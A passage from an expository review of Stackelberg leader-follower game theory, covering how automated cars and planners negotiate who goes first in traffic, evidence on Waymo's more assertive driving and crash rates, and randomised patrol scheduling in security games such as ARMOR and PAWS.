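The automated car's planner uses this model in four steps:

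1. It estimates the driver's current role.
2. For each possible trajectory, it predicts what the driver will conclude about the automated car's role after seeing the first part.
3. It calculates the chance that the driver will then change roles.
4. It chooses the trajectory with the highest expected reward, out of those with at least a 98% predicted chance of keeping the cars 7.5 metres apart.

He and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each setting. This table gives the share in which the automated car reached the line first. The simulated driver always adapted, so the last two columns differ only in the probability the planner assigned to the driver adapting.

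| Driver starts as | Both cars only infer roles | Persuasive planner, assumes driver always adapts | Persuasive planner, assumes 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.0% | 87.8% | 0.0% |
| Follower | 97.9% | 96.4% | 38.9% |

When both cars only inferred roles, the starting roles almost completely determined who went first. The persuasive planner could take the lead from a driver who already had it, and did so in 78.1% of runs even when the driver had only a 30% chance of adapting and the planner assumed a 100% chance.

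Underestimating the driver's willingness to adapt had a much larger effect. When the assumed chance of the driver adapting was 98%, the automated car still went first in 78.9% of runs against a driver who began as leader, but at 95% it never did. He and colleagues attribute the drop to the safety limit. A 5% chance that the driver will keep going exceeds the planner's 2% risk limit, so the automated car stops trying to go first. When the assumed chance was 70%, the automated car let the other car go first in 98.8% of runs, even when that driver had begun by yielding.

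No simulated cars collided or broke the safety limit, but the human driver was a computer model that updated its role as the planner predicted. The results show that the planner can influence that model's role, but a real driver might not notice the signal or might respond by speeding up. The planner also has no special provision for another car that is trying to influence it.

### Learning who will yield in dense traffic

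In traffic with many vehicles, a car may need to follow one neighbour while leading another. In *TSC* (topology-conditioned Stackelberg coordination), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train simulated cars to predict these relations without communicating.

During training, the software uses data on where each pair of cars goes next. It calculates the probability that one car has priority from how close their sideways positions come and whether they cross. A neural network learns to predict these probabilities from what each car can observe at the time. On the road, each car considers up to four neighbours and bases its driving on the two that seem most likely to have priority over it. A neighbour counts as a leader if that probability is clearly above 50%.

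The system also predicts what the leaders will do, but uses those predictions only in training, to estimate how good the follower's situation is. Once trained, a car acts without waiting for its leaders, because its driving policy has already adjusted to what they are likely to do.

Zhang and colleagues remove short loops from the training data, such as A yielding to B, B to C and C to A. On the road, however, each car makes its own predictions, so two cars could still both conclude that they have priority over the other.

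They tested the method in four crowded scenarios with 8 or 20 cars. The table below gives the percentage of time steps in which any car was in a collision. In SigmaRL, an earlier learning method, all cars choose at once. XP-MARL adds a central controller that assigns priorities.

| Scenario | SigmaRL | XP-MARL | TSC | TSC with random priorities | TSC without leader–follower training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
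| Cloverleaf | 1.67 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Skewed intersection | 6.40 | 1.66 | 0.99 | 1.62 | 1.08 |
| Merge | 4.28 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.78 |
| Bypass | 5.06 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 1.79 | 1.91 |

TSC had the fewest collisions in every scenario. Its cars also had the highest average speed in three scenarios and the second highest in the bypass, so slower driving does not explain the result.

Leader–follower training greatly reduced collisions at the merge and the bypass but made very little difference at the skewed intersection, where most of the remaining collisions were with the edge of the road. Limiting each car's attention to two neighbours also reduced collisions. Without that limit, the collision rate rose to 1.00% on the cloverleaf and 2.92% at the skewed intersection, a larger increase than removing leader–follower training caused. Some of TSC's advantage therefore comes from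 ignoring distant or irrelevant cars rather than assigning roles.

These rates are percentages of time steps, so they look lower than they would per trip. Each test lasted a simulated minute, or 1,200 steps, so 0.99% means about 12 steps with a collision every minute. All the cars ran the same trained policy. A car with a different policy, or a human driver, might not yield when the others predict it will.

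### Letting a regulator choose the order

The order can affect everyone's payoff, not only who gets ahead. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games*, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 40, 40 | 0, 0 |
| Row 2 | 80, 0 | 20, 20 |

If the row player leads, it commits to row 1, the column player replies with column 1, and both get 40. If the column player leads, the row player replies with row 2 to either column, so the column player chooses column 2 and both get 20. Both would therefore accept a regulator who gave the row player the lead.

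When aircraft plan in order, the first plans its path, the second plans around the first, and so on. Finding the best order gets harder as the number of players grows, because three aircraft can plan in 6 orders but eight can plan in 40,320. Hu and colleagues' method, Branch and Play, lets an air traffic controller or fleet operator find the order with the lowest total cost without trying them all.

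Branch and Play starts with partial orders, in which only the first few aircraft have places. It estimates the total cost as if the others could ignore one another, which makes the estimate optimistic. If that estimate is worse than the cost of the best complete order so far, the method discards every order that begins the same way. If two of the remaining aircraft would not collide, it doesn't matter which plans first, so the method checks only one of the two possibilities.

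Hu and colleagues compared four approaches in 100 simulated trials for each number of aircraft. The figures are the average time until the last aircraft arrived, followed in brackets by the share of trials that took more than 55 seconds.

| Aircraft | No order (Nash) | Random order | First come, first served | Branch and Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44.5 s (36%) | 25.0 s (0%) | 25.8 s (1%) | 20.4 s (0%) |
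| 5 | 48.3 s (64%) | 28.8 s (2%) | 29.3 s (6%) | 20.5 s (1%) |
| 6 | 50.9 s (96%) | 33.6 s (20%) | 31.8 s (9%) | 22.2 s (2%) |

Going from no order to a random order saved more time than going from a random order to the best one. This suggests that agreeing on an order matters more than which order is chosen, although the planner with no order (Nash) used a different solution method, which may account for part of the first saving. With four or five aircraft, first come, first served was no better than a random order.

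The regulator can change the order as the situation develops. In a test with four miniature trucks, Branch and Play made a truck already on a roundabout yield to two about to enter. This went against normal traffic rules but meant neither entering truck had to wait. In 20 simulated trials, Branch and Play brought a group of drones into formation in an average of 67 seconds, compared with 89 seconds for a random order.

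The method finds the best order only if its estimates for partial orders never exceed the true cost, and the fast path planner used in these tests doesn't guarantee that. The method also handles only interactions in which the vehicles try to avoid collisions. Most importantly, every vehicle has to obey the regulator and share its planned path. The regulator also needs to know each vehicle's costs, so an operator might exaggerate the cost of delay to get an earlier place in the order. Minimising the total cost can also leave the same vehicle waiting every time, though Hu and colleagues note that a regulator could minimise the worst individual cost instead.

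Liu and colleagues replace the search with learning. One part of their system chooses an order for the current situation, and the agents act in that order. They tested it on simulated robots, with each agent controlling some of a robot's joints. The system had the highest average reward of five methods on all four tasks, beating the second-best by about 5% to 31%. On one task it used each of the two possible orders about half the time, even though one of them worked better when used throughout.

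Performance on that task fell when the system reconsidered the order too rarely. The agents could change places that often without a dispute because they shared a reward, whereas a driver who loses priority arrives later.

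## How people treat cars that yield and cars that insist

A car that gives way in every conflict avoids the crashes that happen when both sides commit to the same space. But people who meet such a car repeatedly have a reason to go first even when it isn't their turn.

### A one-lane bridge

*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested this with an online game. A person and an automated car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and whichever started closer had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took to reach the other side. Each played 20 rounds and started closer in half of them.

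The 18 people in the control group met a car that was always cautious. It waited if it had started further away. If it had started closer, it drove onto the bridge but backed off when the person came too. Cooper and colleagues counted a round as bullying if the car had the right of way and the person forced it back and finished first, or if the person kept the car from finishing within 26 seconds. The 37 people in the experimental group met a car that was equally cautious until someone bullied it. It then punished that person in the next round and went back to cooperating once the person respected the right of way.

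Write π for the car's policy, M(π) for the person's best response to it, and V for each side's expected payoff. The punishing policy solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ V_{\text{car}}(\pi,M(\pi))\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{\text{person}}(\pi,M(\pi))\le\theta.$$

This is the ordinary Stackelberg leader's problem with a cap, θ, on the follower's earnings. Cooper and colleagues call the solution a Stackelberg punishment. Without the cap, the car does best by always crossing first. A car designed only to minimize the person's earnings would block the bridge indefinitely and never get across. With θ set at 2 cents, the car blocks the person for 18 seconds and then finishes crossing.

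The researchers computed this policy on a simplified version of the game, in which the person gets about 12 cents if the car yields and 10 cents if the car crosses first without delay. Bullying therefore gains the person about 2 cents, but it costs them at least 8 cents in the next round. Like the machine in the third cursor experiment, the car leads by committing to a rule for responding, even though it gives way when it is bullied.

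About 85% of participants (47 of 55) bullied the car at least once. All 16 bullies in the control group did it again, compared with 17 of 31 in the experimental group, a statistically significant difference. Control participants knew they were taking advantage, since only 32% of them described their driving as fair. In the experimental group, 73% did.

The punishing car also honked while a person was bullying it and throughout each punishing round, which makes the result harder to interpret. Cooper and colleagues found that without the horn, people did not understand why the car behaved as it did. Some participants may have stopped because the car honked at them, not because they lost money. Comments in the exit survey suggest the money was the main reason, but a proper test would need one car that honks without punishing and another that punishes silently.

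This policy would also be hard to use on a real road. Each participant met the same car 20 times, so the car punished the person who had bullied it. A driver who cuts off an automated car in a city may not meet it again for months. Unless the car could recognise that driver, it would punish somebody else. Blocking a bridge for 18 seconds would also delay everyone waiting behind.

### Pedestrians and the freezing robot problem

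Pedestrians can exploit a cautious car even more easily than drivers can. If a car stops whenever someone is in its path, people learn they can always step out, and the car may hardly move on a busy street. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested a car that usually yields but sometimes doesn't.

Their car uses a model called Sequential Chicken, in which neither side leads. The model divides each path into boxes and time into turns. On each turn, the car and the pedestrian simultaneously choose to move one box (slow) or two (fast). If they reach the crossing point together, they crash and both receive a penalty, which is the number of seconds someone would give up to avoid the crash.

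Let v(y, x) be the pair of payoffs the two sides can expect when the car is y boxes from the crossing point and the pedestrian is x boxes away. Then

$$v(y,x)=\text{Nash value of}\begin{bmatrix} v(y-1,\,x-1) & v(y-1,\,x-2)\\ v(y-2,\,x-1) & v(y-2,\,x-2)\end{bmatrix}.$$

The rows are the car's choices and the columns are the pedestrian's. The software solves the positions next to the crossing point first and works outwards.

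When a car and a pedestrian are equally close to the point where their paths cross, the equilibrium is for both to randomise. If only one slows down, the tie is broken and both can go fast from then on. Slowing down is not safe in itself, because they are still on course to collide if both do it. Near the crossing point, making the same choice as the other is bad whichever choice it is, and each yields with a probability close to one half. Further away, each yields less often because there is still time to settle who goes first. The pedestrian has a reason to yield because there is a small chance that the car won't.

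Soni and Fox tested the model with 27 people, who each crossed 20 times in front of a real one-passenger vehicle. For safety, the researchers limited the vehicle to 0.2 metres per second, and they slowed the participants to match by having them place one foot on each floor tile. A safety passenger held down a switch that would stop the vehicle at once if released.

The researchers recorded 572 contested states, moments when the vehicle and the pedestrian were on course to meet. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of them. The experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after a pedestrian won and further away after a pedestrian lost, which produced plenty of contested states but also pushed the result towards an even split. The 57% therefore doesn't measure how often pedestrians would win on a street.

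The model fitted the pedestrians' behaviour best when it treated a crash as equivalent to a 3-second delay, although the vehicle's own software used 100 seconds. Nobody would accept being hit by a car to save a few seconds, so the figure probably reflects the experiment, in which the vehicle was too slow to do much harm and participants knew that someone would stop it. The safety passenger made three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved all said they had been testing the operator on purpose and would otherwise have been less aggressive. The model also treats a very close pass as a crash, so the 3 seconds may partly reflect the discomfort of a near miss.

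The model matched the pedestrians' yielding well at distances between 1 and 4 metres. Within the last metre, almost everyone yielded, although the model predicts that only about half would. Since no participant faced a vehicle that always yielded, the experiment can't show how much randomising helps a frozen car. On a real road, the method would also require some risk of the car hitting a person. Soni and Fox suggest that the discomfort of a close pass might be enough of a threat, which would let the car avoid actual collisions.

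### Odds that people have to infer

The earlier calculations of the best mixed commitment assumed that the follower knew the leader's probabilities, but pedestrians have to judge how often a car will stop from what they have seen it do. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023) shows that a car in this position should usually randomise less. The payoffs in the paper's example are as follows, with the car's first.

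| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Car stops | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Car proceeds | 2, 0 | −8, 1 |

The −8 is the penalty for an emergency stop. A pedestrian who crosses without waiting gets 1 instead of 2 because they risk a fine for jaywalking.

Suppose the car stops with probability p. A pedestrian who knows p expects 2p from waiting and 1 from crossing, and so waits if p is above 1/2. The car then gets 2(1 − p) on average, so it does best with p just above 1/2, where it averages close to 1.

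Now suppose the pedestrian has seen the car only once before and expects it to do the same again. With probability p the car stopped last time, so the pedestrian waits. Otherwise the pedestrian crosses. The car's expected payoff is

$$p\cdot 2(1-p)-(1-p)\cdot 8(1-p),$$

which is about −1.5 when p is close to 1/2. The best choice is now p = 0.9, and even that earns only 0.1. The next table extends the calculation to a pedestrian who has seen nine encounters and goes by what the car did in most of them.

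| Chance that the car stops | Car's payoff after 1 encounter | After 9 encounters | If the pedestrian knows the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.80 | −0.27 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | −0.13 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The 0.6 car would do best with an informed pedestrian, but it does worst with one who is still learning. After nine encounters, a pedestrian still misjudges it more than a quarter of the time, and each mistake can lead to an emergency stop.

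Karabag and colleagues prove a general limit on this loss. If the payoffs are scaled so that the leader's best and worst outcomes differ by 1, the leader's expected loss after k encounters, compared with facing a fully informed follower, is at most

$$\frac{\nu}{d\sqrt{k}},\qquad \nu=\sqrt{\sum_i x_i(1-x_i)}.$$

Here x_i is the probability of the leader's action i, and ν measures how random the strategy is. ν is zero for a leader who always does the same thing. d is the distance from the strategy to the nearest mix at which the follower would respond differently. In the pedestrian game, raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts ν/d from 4.9 to 0.75, because the car's strategy becomes less random and moves further from the pedestrian's switching point. The limit is far above the actual loss in this example, so it is more useful for comparing strategies than for predicting payoffs.

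To test this with people, Karabag and colleagues had 24 participants drive a simulated car up to a T-intersection, with the same payoffs given as points. Each participant met two automated cars, 15 times each. The cars' chances of stopping ranged from 10% to 90%, and about eight people met each type. The car that stopped 60% of the time averaged a negative payoff, worse than the cars that stopped 75% or 90% of the time. Participants quickly learned how often the most predictable cars stopped, but their estimates varied more for cars in the middle of the range.

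Cars that usually proceeded did better than the theory predicted, because participants stopped more often than their payoffs justified. An assertive car may therefore benefit from people's caution at first. But 15 encounters are too few to show how long that caution would last.

### Drivers who stop yielding

People can learn how a car behaves and then change how they respond to it. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025), 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator met an automated car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car tried to slow the human driver down, for example by merging in front. It planned as a Stackelberg leader, treating every encounter as a new game in which the person would respond as a follower.

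This worked at first, but by the end the online participants chose to pass the car significantly more often, and the people in the simulator got further along the road. The simulator drivers had practised until they scored like experts before they met the car, so better driving skills are unlikely to explain the change. The online participants' behaviour did not change significantly at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded to begin with.

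Sagheb and colleagues then built a planner that allows for such changes. They tested it on simulated drivers who begin as followers but start to lead if the car has cut in front of them in more than three of the last six encounters. After a crash, these drivers go back to following. Over 100 encounters, the new planner slowed the drivers more than the standard Stackelberg planner did, and had fewer collisions. The standard planner kept planning as if drivers who had become leaders would still yield. The same role conflict made the miniature cars crash. But the researchers chose the switching rule, so the simulation doesn't show how many cut-ins a real driver will tolerate.

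In another experiment, 20 people each met cars with different planners 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. The new planner still slowed them more than the standard one, and they found it harder to predict. Adding random noise to the standard planner's controls was less effective. Unpredictability also helped a drone that crossed paths with 11 people on foot. The drone spent less time reversing when it varied how close a person could come before it backed away than when it used a fixed distance.

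These results seem to contradict Karabag and colleagues, who found that a car should be predictable. The findings probably differ because the cars had different goals. In the pedestrian game, suppose the car usually stops, but the pedestrian wrongly concludes that it usually proceeds and so crosses without waiting. The pedestrian then does worse on average than by waiting, and the car sometimes has to brake hard, so the car benefits when people can predict it. Sagheb and colleagues' car earned its reward by slowing people down, and people who could predict it found ways around it. Karabag and colleagues' theory allows for this, since a leader in a nearly pure conflict loses little if the follower misreads it.

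A car company would have to decide which of these situations its cars are in. Keeping people uncertain may preserve a car's advantage at an intersection, but also makes it harder for a pedestrian to judge whether it is safe to cross.

### Cooperation with machines in the United States and Japan

Some people may treat a machine differently from a human even when both behave the same way. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared about 600 people in Japan with about 600 in the United States. Each played a single game for money with either a person or an AI agent. The researchers set the AI agent to cooperate as often as people in the same role had.

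In one game, called the Trust game, the first player can stop immediately, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then either shares, which gives both 70, or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. These are the percentages of second players who shared after the first player trusted them.

| | Human first player | AI first player |
|---|---|---|
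| United States | 75% | 34% |
| Japan | 66% | 56% |

In the American sample, people were less than half as likely to share with an AI agent as with a human, while the difference in Japan was not statistically significant. The AI agent had already made its choice, so an expectation of betrayal can't explain why the Americans shared less with it. Americans who took advantage of a cooperative AI agent in either game reported little guilt, an average of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.5 in Japan.

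The first player in this game is a leader who can't take back the decision to trust. An AI agent that trusts an American second player gets an average of about 24 points, less than the 30 for stopping. A human who does the same gets about 53. In Japan, both humans and AI agents do better by trusting than by stopping, with AI agents averaging about 39 points.

The second game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at once and each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Americans cooperated with AI agents 36% of the time and with humans 49% of the time. In Japan, the rates were 41% and 42%.

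This suggests that the bullying on the one-lane bridge, which Cooper and colleagues studied only in Americans, might be less common in Japan. But Karpus and colleagues' participants played once, for small sums, and could not injure anyone. Someone who takes 30 extra points from an AI agent may still hesitate to pull out in front of a moving car. An automated car may also have passengers, and people might feel worse about delaying them than about taking points from software.

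### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has made its cars less ready to give way. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reported that the cars had been the most polite drivers in San Francisco. In a radio interview, Connecticut Public's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), she said that when a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop at the same time, the Waymo would always let the other driver go. By late 2025, a Waymo that arrived first had become more likely to take its turn.

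The change was deliberate. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive," which was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. He said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. A car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck, for example, will now cross a double yellow line to get around it, as a human driver would.

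Some of the behaviour people noticed has little to do with who goes first. Police stopped one Waymo for an illegal U-turn, and witnesses saw others change lanes without signalling. Waymo says it designs its cars to respect the rules of the road. The public evidence for the change in who goes first is the company's own description and a handful of anecdotes. Waymo has not published how often its cars now go first, or whether other drivers now yield to them more.

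The data on crashes are much better. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four cities. Its study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026), found that the Waymos had 68% fewer crashes per mile. The researchers counted only crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police, which left 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, it was 4% higher.

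This is strong evidence that the cars were safer than human drivers overall, but it can't show whether yielding made them safer. A Waymo also never drives drunk, gets tired or looks at a phone. Any of these differences could account for much of the 68%. The crashes also date from 2021 to 2024, before the reported change in driving style, so they don't show how safe the more assertive cars are.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. Six of those happened while the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. When a Waymo made a mistake, it was usually too cautious, such as when it stopped on a freeway just past an entrance ramp.

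There isn't enough data to tell whether yielding is now more dangerous than going first. Cars stop and yield constantly, but nobody has published how many of those stops ended safely, so there is no crash rate for yielding to compare with the rate for going first. Waymo's own figures to the end of 2025 show 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, close to the 81% that IIHS found for the earlier years. This similarity doesn't show that assertiveness had no effect, because the two estimates use different methods and Waymo was expanding its service and updating its software.

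Assertive behaviour can also go wrong when the other side does not intend to yield. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes an incident on November 6, 2026, when highway patrol officers were holding back traffic on a California freeway to clear debris. A Waymo edged towards a gap near the patrol cars, the officers closed the gap, and the car went back into line. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that California regulators banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways that month after several incidents, including this one. The car may have failed to recognise a police operation, which would be a problem of perception rather than of role.

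Waymo could directly measure the effects of having its cars go first or wait. When one of its cars reaches a four-way stop at the same time as another driver, the software could choose between the two at random, within safe limits. The company could then compare near misses, delays and the other drivers' reactions. The experiment would have to run for months to show whether people who meet the cars every day learn to yield to them or to push in front.

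## Defenders who commit first in security games

Airport police repeat their patrols, so anyone planning an attack can watch them for weeks before choosing a target. Researchers therefore model the defender as a Stackelberg leader, who commits first to the probability of guarding each place. The attacker learns these probabilities and picks the best target, but doesn't learn where the guards will be on a given day because the defender draws each day's schedule at random.

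### One guard and two targets

Suppose one guard can protect one of two targets. The first is worth 10 to an attacker if unguarded, the second is worth 5, and a guarded target is worth nothing. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the guard is at the first target with probability c and otherwise at the second, the attacker expects 10(1 − c) from the first target and 5c from the second. The defender does best when these are equal, which happens at c = 2/3 and leaves the attacker expecting about 3.33 from either target.

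If the guard always stays at the first target, the attacker attacks the second and gets 5. Choosing which target to guard by flipping a fair coin is no better, because the attacker then attacks the first target and again expects 5. Randomising helps only if the odds reflect what the targets are worth.

The defender also has to keep each day's draw secret. An attacker who finds out each morning where the guard is gets 5 on two days out of three and 10 on the third, an average of 6.67.

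### Airports, ports and trains

The police at Los Angeles International Airport (LAX) have used this approach since August 2007. Their system, ARMOR, sets when and where they put checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and which of the eight terminals their dog teams patrol. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the developers consulted airport security experts about the damage an attack on each terminal would do, which was estimated partly from passenger numbers. The software computes the best commitment against several types of attacker, then randomly draws a schedule from it.

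*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day and rotated it through a fixed sequence. A patient observer could have worked out which road the police would check next.

Other agencies then adopted or tested similar systems, most of which *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) lists.

| System | User | What it schedules |
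|---|---|---|
| IRIS | US Federal Air Marshal Service, from 2009 | Armed marshals on flights |
| PROTECT | US Coast Guard | Patrol boats in ports |
| GUARDS | US Transportation Security Administration (tested) | Security activities inside airports |
| TRUSTS | Los Angeles Metro (tested) | Patrols against fare evasion, crime and terrorism |
| PAWS | Wildlife parks | Ranger patrols against poaching |

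Commitment also lets a defender bluff. Perrault and colleagues describe a plan for drones to flash a light at poachers to suggest a ranger is coming. In the best scheme, the drone always signals when a ranger is near and sometimes signals when none is. Suppose a ranger is near on 20% of occasions, and poachers leave if they think the chance is at least 40%. The drone can then signal on 37.5% of the occasions when no ranger is near, and the light will drive poachers off 50% of the time, compared with 20% if the drone never bluffed. If it bluffed any more often, poachers would ignore the light. So far, the evidence that such signals help comes from simulations.

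### What the evaluations measured

Taylor and colleagues report that, in the model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six teams that chose terminals with equal probability. The calculation assumes that attackers have the payoffs the experts gave them and choose the best target, so it provides little evidence about real attackers. The result doesn't depend much on how attackers choose between equally good targets.

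The field evidence from the airport is weak. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints turned up firearms and led to five arrests. Perrault and colleagues add that seizures of guns and drugs rose significantly after the police adopted the system. But the police also got a bigger budget and began running several checkpoints a day, which would have raised seizures under any schedule. The model also describes terrorists, and most people who carry a gun to an airport are not terrorists.

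The Coast Guard's data has a similar problem. Its patrols became less predictable with PROTECT, and it reported more illicit activity in the port without using more boats. The patrols were probably noticing more of the activity, but the activity itself could also have increased. Nobody can count the attacks that a patrol deterred, and Taylor and colleagues point out that switching a security system on and off to measure its effect would be impractical and possibly unethical.

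Fare evasion is common and fairly harmless, so researchers could properly compare patrol schedules. In *Security Games in the Field* (2014), Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues tested patrols on a 22-station line of the Los Angeles Metro over 21 weekdays. On 11 days, a team of two officers followed game-theoretic schedules. On the other 10, the team's schedule gave every option equal probability, but the officers could adjust it based on what they saw. The game-theoretic schedules produced 15.52 captures per half hour of patrolling, compared with 9.55 for the others, a statistically significant difference.

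This is the best field result for any of these systems, but it doesn't isolate the value of committing first. An earlier version had failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept pulling officers off their schedules, so the researchers rebuilt it to give officers a new plan after each interruption. This replanning may account for some of the gain. Passengers also had little chance to learn the odds in 21 days of mixed schedules. If they had, a good schedule might have produced fewer captures because fewer people would have tried to ride free.

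Delle Fave and colleagues also ran an eight-hour counter-terrorism exercise with 80 officers at ten stations. Observers agreed more strongly with 11 of 12 statements about security when the software set the schedule than when people did. However, the officers followed the human schedules first, so they had already practised when they switched to the software's. The observers also rated only how secure the stations seemed.

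In tests of PAWS over eight months in a Ugandan park, rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre in areas the system had marked as high-risk as in areas it had marked as low-risk. The system can evidently predict where poachers go, but the tests did not measure whether poachers watch the patrols and respond to the odds.

### Does it matter whether anyone is watching?

Some attackers study patrols and others don't, and the police may not know which kind they face. Korzhyk and colleagues asked whether this uncertainty should change how the police patrol. In their model, each guard covers a schedule, which is a set of targets the guard can protect together, and the attacker chooses one target. If that target is guarded, the defender does better and the attacker does worse than if it were unguarded. The model places no other restrictions on how each side values the targets.

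"Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games" proves that if every subset of a schedule (the set of targets one team can cover at once) is also an allowed schedule, then every Stackelberg strategy of the defender is also a Nash strategy. This condition holds at LAX, where each team covers one target at a time. The defender can then use its Stackelberg strategy whether or not the attacker observes it before acting. The defender also doesn't have to worry about which Nash strategy to choose, because any of its equilibrium strategies forms an equilibrium with any of the attacker's.

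The first half of the proof shows that the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that hold the attacker's best available payoff to its lowest possible level, E*. This is a standard result when one side's gain is the other's loss. To extend it, Korzhyk and colleagues replace the defender's payoffs with the opposite of the attacker's and rescale the probability of attack on each target, a_i, to compensate:

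$$\bar a_i=\lambda\,a_i\,\frac{\Delta U_d(i)}{\Delta U_a(i)}.$$

Here ΔU_d(i) is how much guarding target i helps the defender if that target is attacked, ΔU_a(i) is how much it hurts the attacker, and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The attacker still attacks the same targets, and the defender still ranks its strategies in the same order, so the same defender strategies are in equilibrium in both games.

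The second half shows that a best commitment also holds the attacker to E*. Suppose a best commitment C left the attacker with more than E*. The attacker's favourite targets under C would then be worth more than E* to the attacker, so any strategy that holds the attacker to E* must guard them more heavily than C does. The defender could start from such a strategy and guard those targets less, until each is worth very slightly more than E* to the attacker. The attacker would still prefer them to all other targets, and the defender would still guard them more heavily than under C. This would leave the defender better off than under C, so C cannot be a best commitment. This step needs the condition on subsets, because the defender must be able to guard one target less without changing how the others are guarded.

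The defender's payoff can differ between the two cases even when its strategy is the same. In a modified version of the two-target example, the defender loses 1 if an attacker hits the first target unguarded and 20 if an attacker hits the second unguarded. The attacker's payoffs stay at 10 and 5, so the defender should still guard the first target two-thirds of the time.

If the attacker is watching, the defender can lower that probability slightly to make the first target the attacker's better choice, and the defender then loses about 0.33 on average. If the attacker isn't watching, in the Nash equilibrium the attacker hits the second target once in 21 times, and the defender loses 0.95. Imperfect observation, which threatened the leader's advantage in Bagwell's model, gives this defender no reason to change its schedule, though the defender still does better when the attacker is watching.

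### When the two strategies differ

Air marshals don't meet the condition on subsets, because a marshal who flies out also has to fly back. In principle, a marshal could travel as an ordinary passenger on one leg, but attackers would have to believe that the marshal would not intervene in a hijacking on that leg, and it is hard to convince them of that.

Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with four targets and one guard, who can cover either the first two or the last two. Each cell lists two payoffs, the first if the target is guarded and the second if it is unguarded.

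| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 10, 9 | −2, −3 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Attacker | 2, 5 | 3, 4 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

The defender wants the attacker to choose target 1. If the guard covers the first pair with probability p, the attacker expects 5 − 3p from target 1 and 4 − p from target 2, so target 1 is at least as good when p is at most 1/2. The best commitment is p = 1/2, which gives the defender 9.5. The guard spends the other half of the time on two targets that nobody would attack. In simultaneous play, the defender has no reason to guard those targets, so it always covers the first pair, the attacker chooses target 2, and the defender gets −2.

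If the defender uses p = 1/2 against an attacker who isn't watching and chooses target 2 anyway, it gets −2.5, so it risks half a point for a possible gain of 11.5. Committing is worthwhile here if the chance that the attacker is watching is more than about 4%.

Such cases seem to be rare when the attacker can attack only one target. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. When guards had to cover fixed groups of two or three targets (schedules), the Stackelberg strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games, and the share fell to zero as the number of possible schedules grew. Air marshals have a great many possible tours, so such cases may also be rare for them.

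When the attacker could hit two or three targets at once, the strategies differed much more often, even when each guard could cover any one target. In one of the paper's examples, the defender has one guard and the attacker hits two of three targets.

| | Target 1 | Targets 2 and 3, each |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | −10, −11 | 0, −3 |
| Attacker | 1, 3 | 0, 2 |

An attack on target 1 is a disaster for the defender even if the guard is there, so the main reason to guard it is to make the attacker choose another target. The best commitment covers target 1 with probability 2/3 and each of the others with probability 1/6. The attacker then hits targets 2 and 3, and the defender gets −5. Guarding target 1 can't deter an attacker who isn't watching. In the Nash equilibrium, the defender leaves target 1 unguarded, the attacker always hits it, and the defender gets −12.5.

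Korzhyk and colleagues suggest modelling the defender's uncertainty directly by assigning a probability to the attacker seeing the odds behind the defender's schedule. If a strategy is both a Stackelberg and a Nash strategy, it remains an equilibrium strategy whatever that probability is. Otherwise, the best schedule may be neither a Stackelberg nor a Nash strategy.

### Attackers who make mistakes

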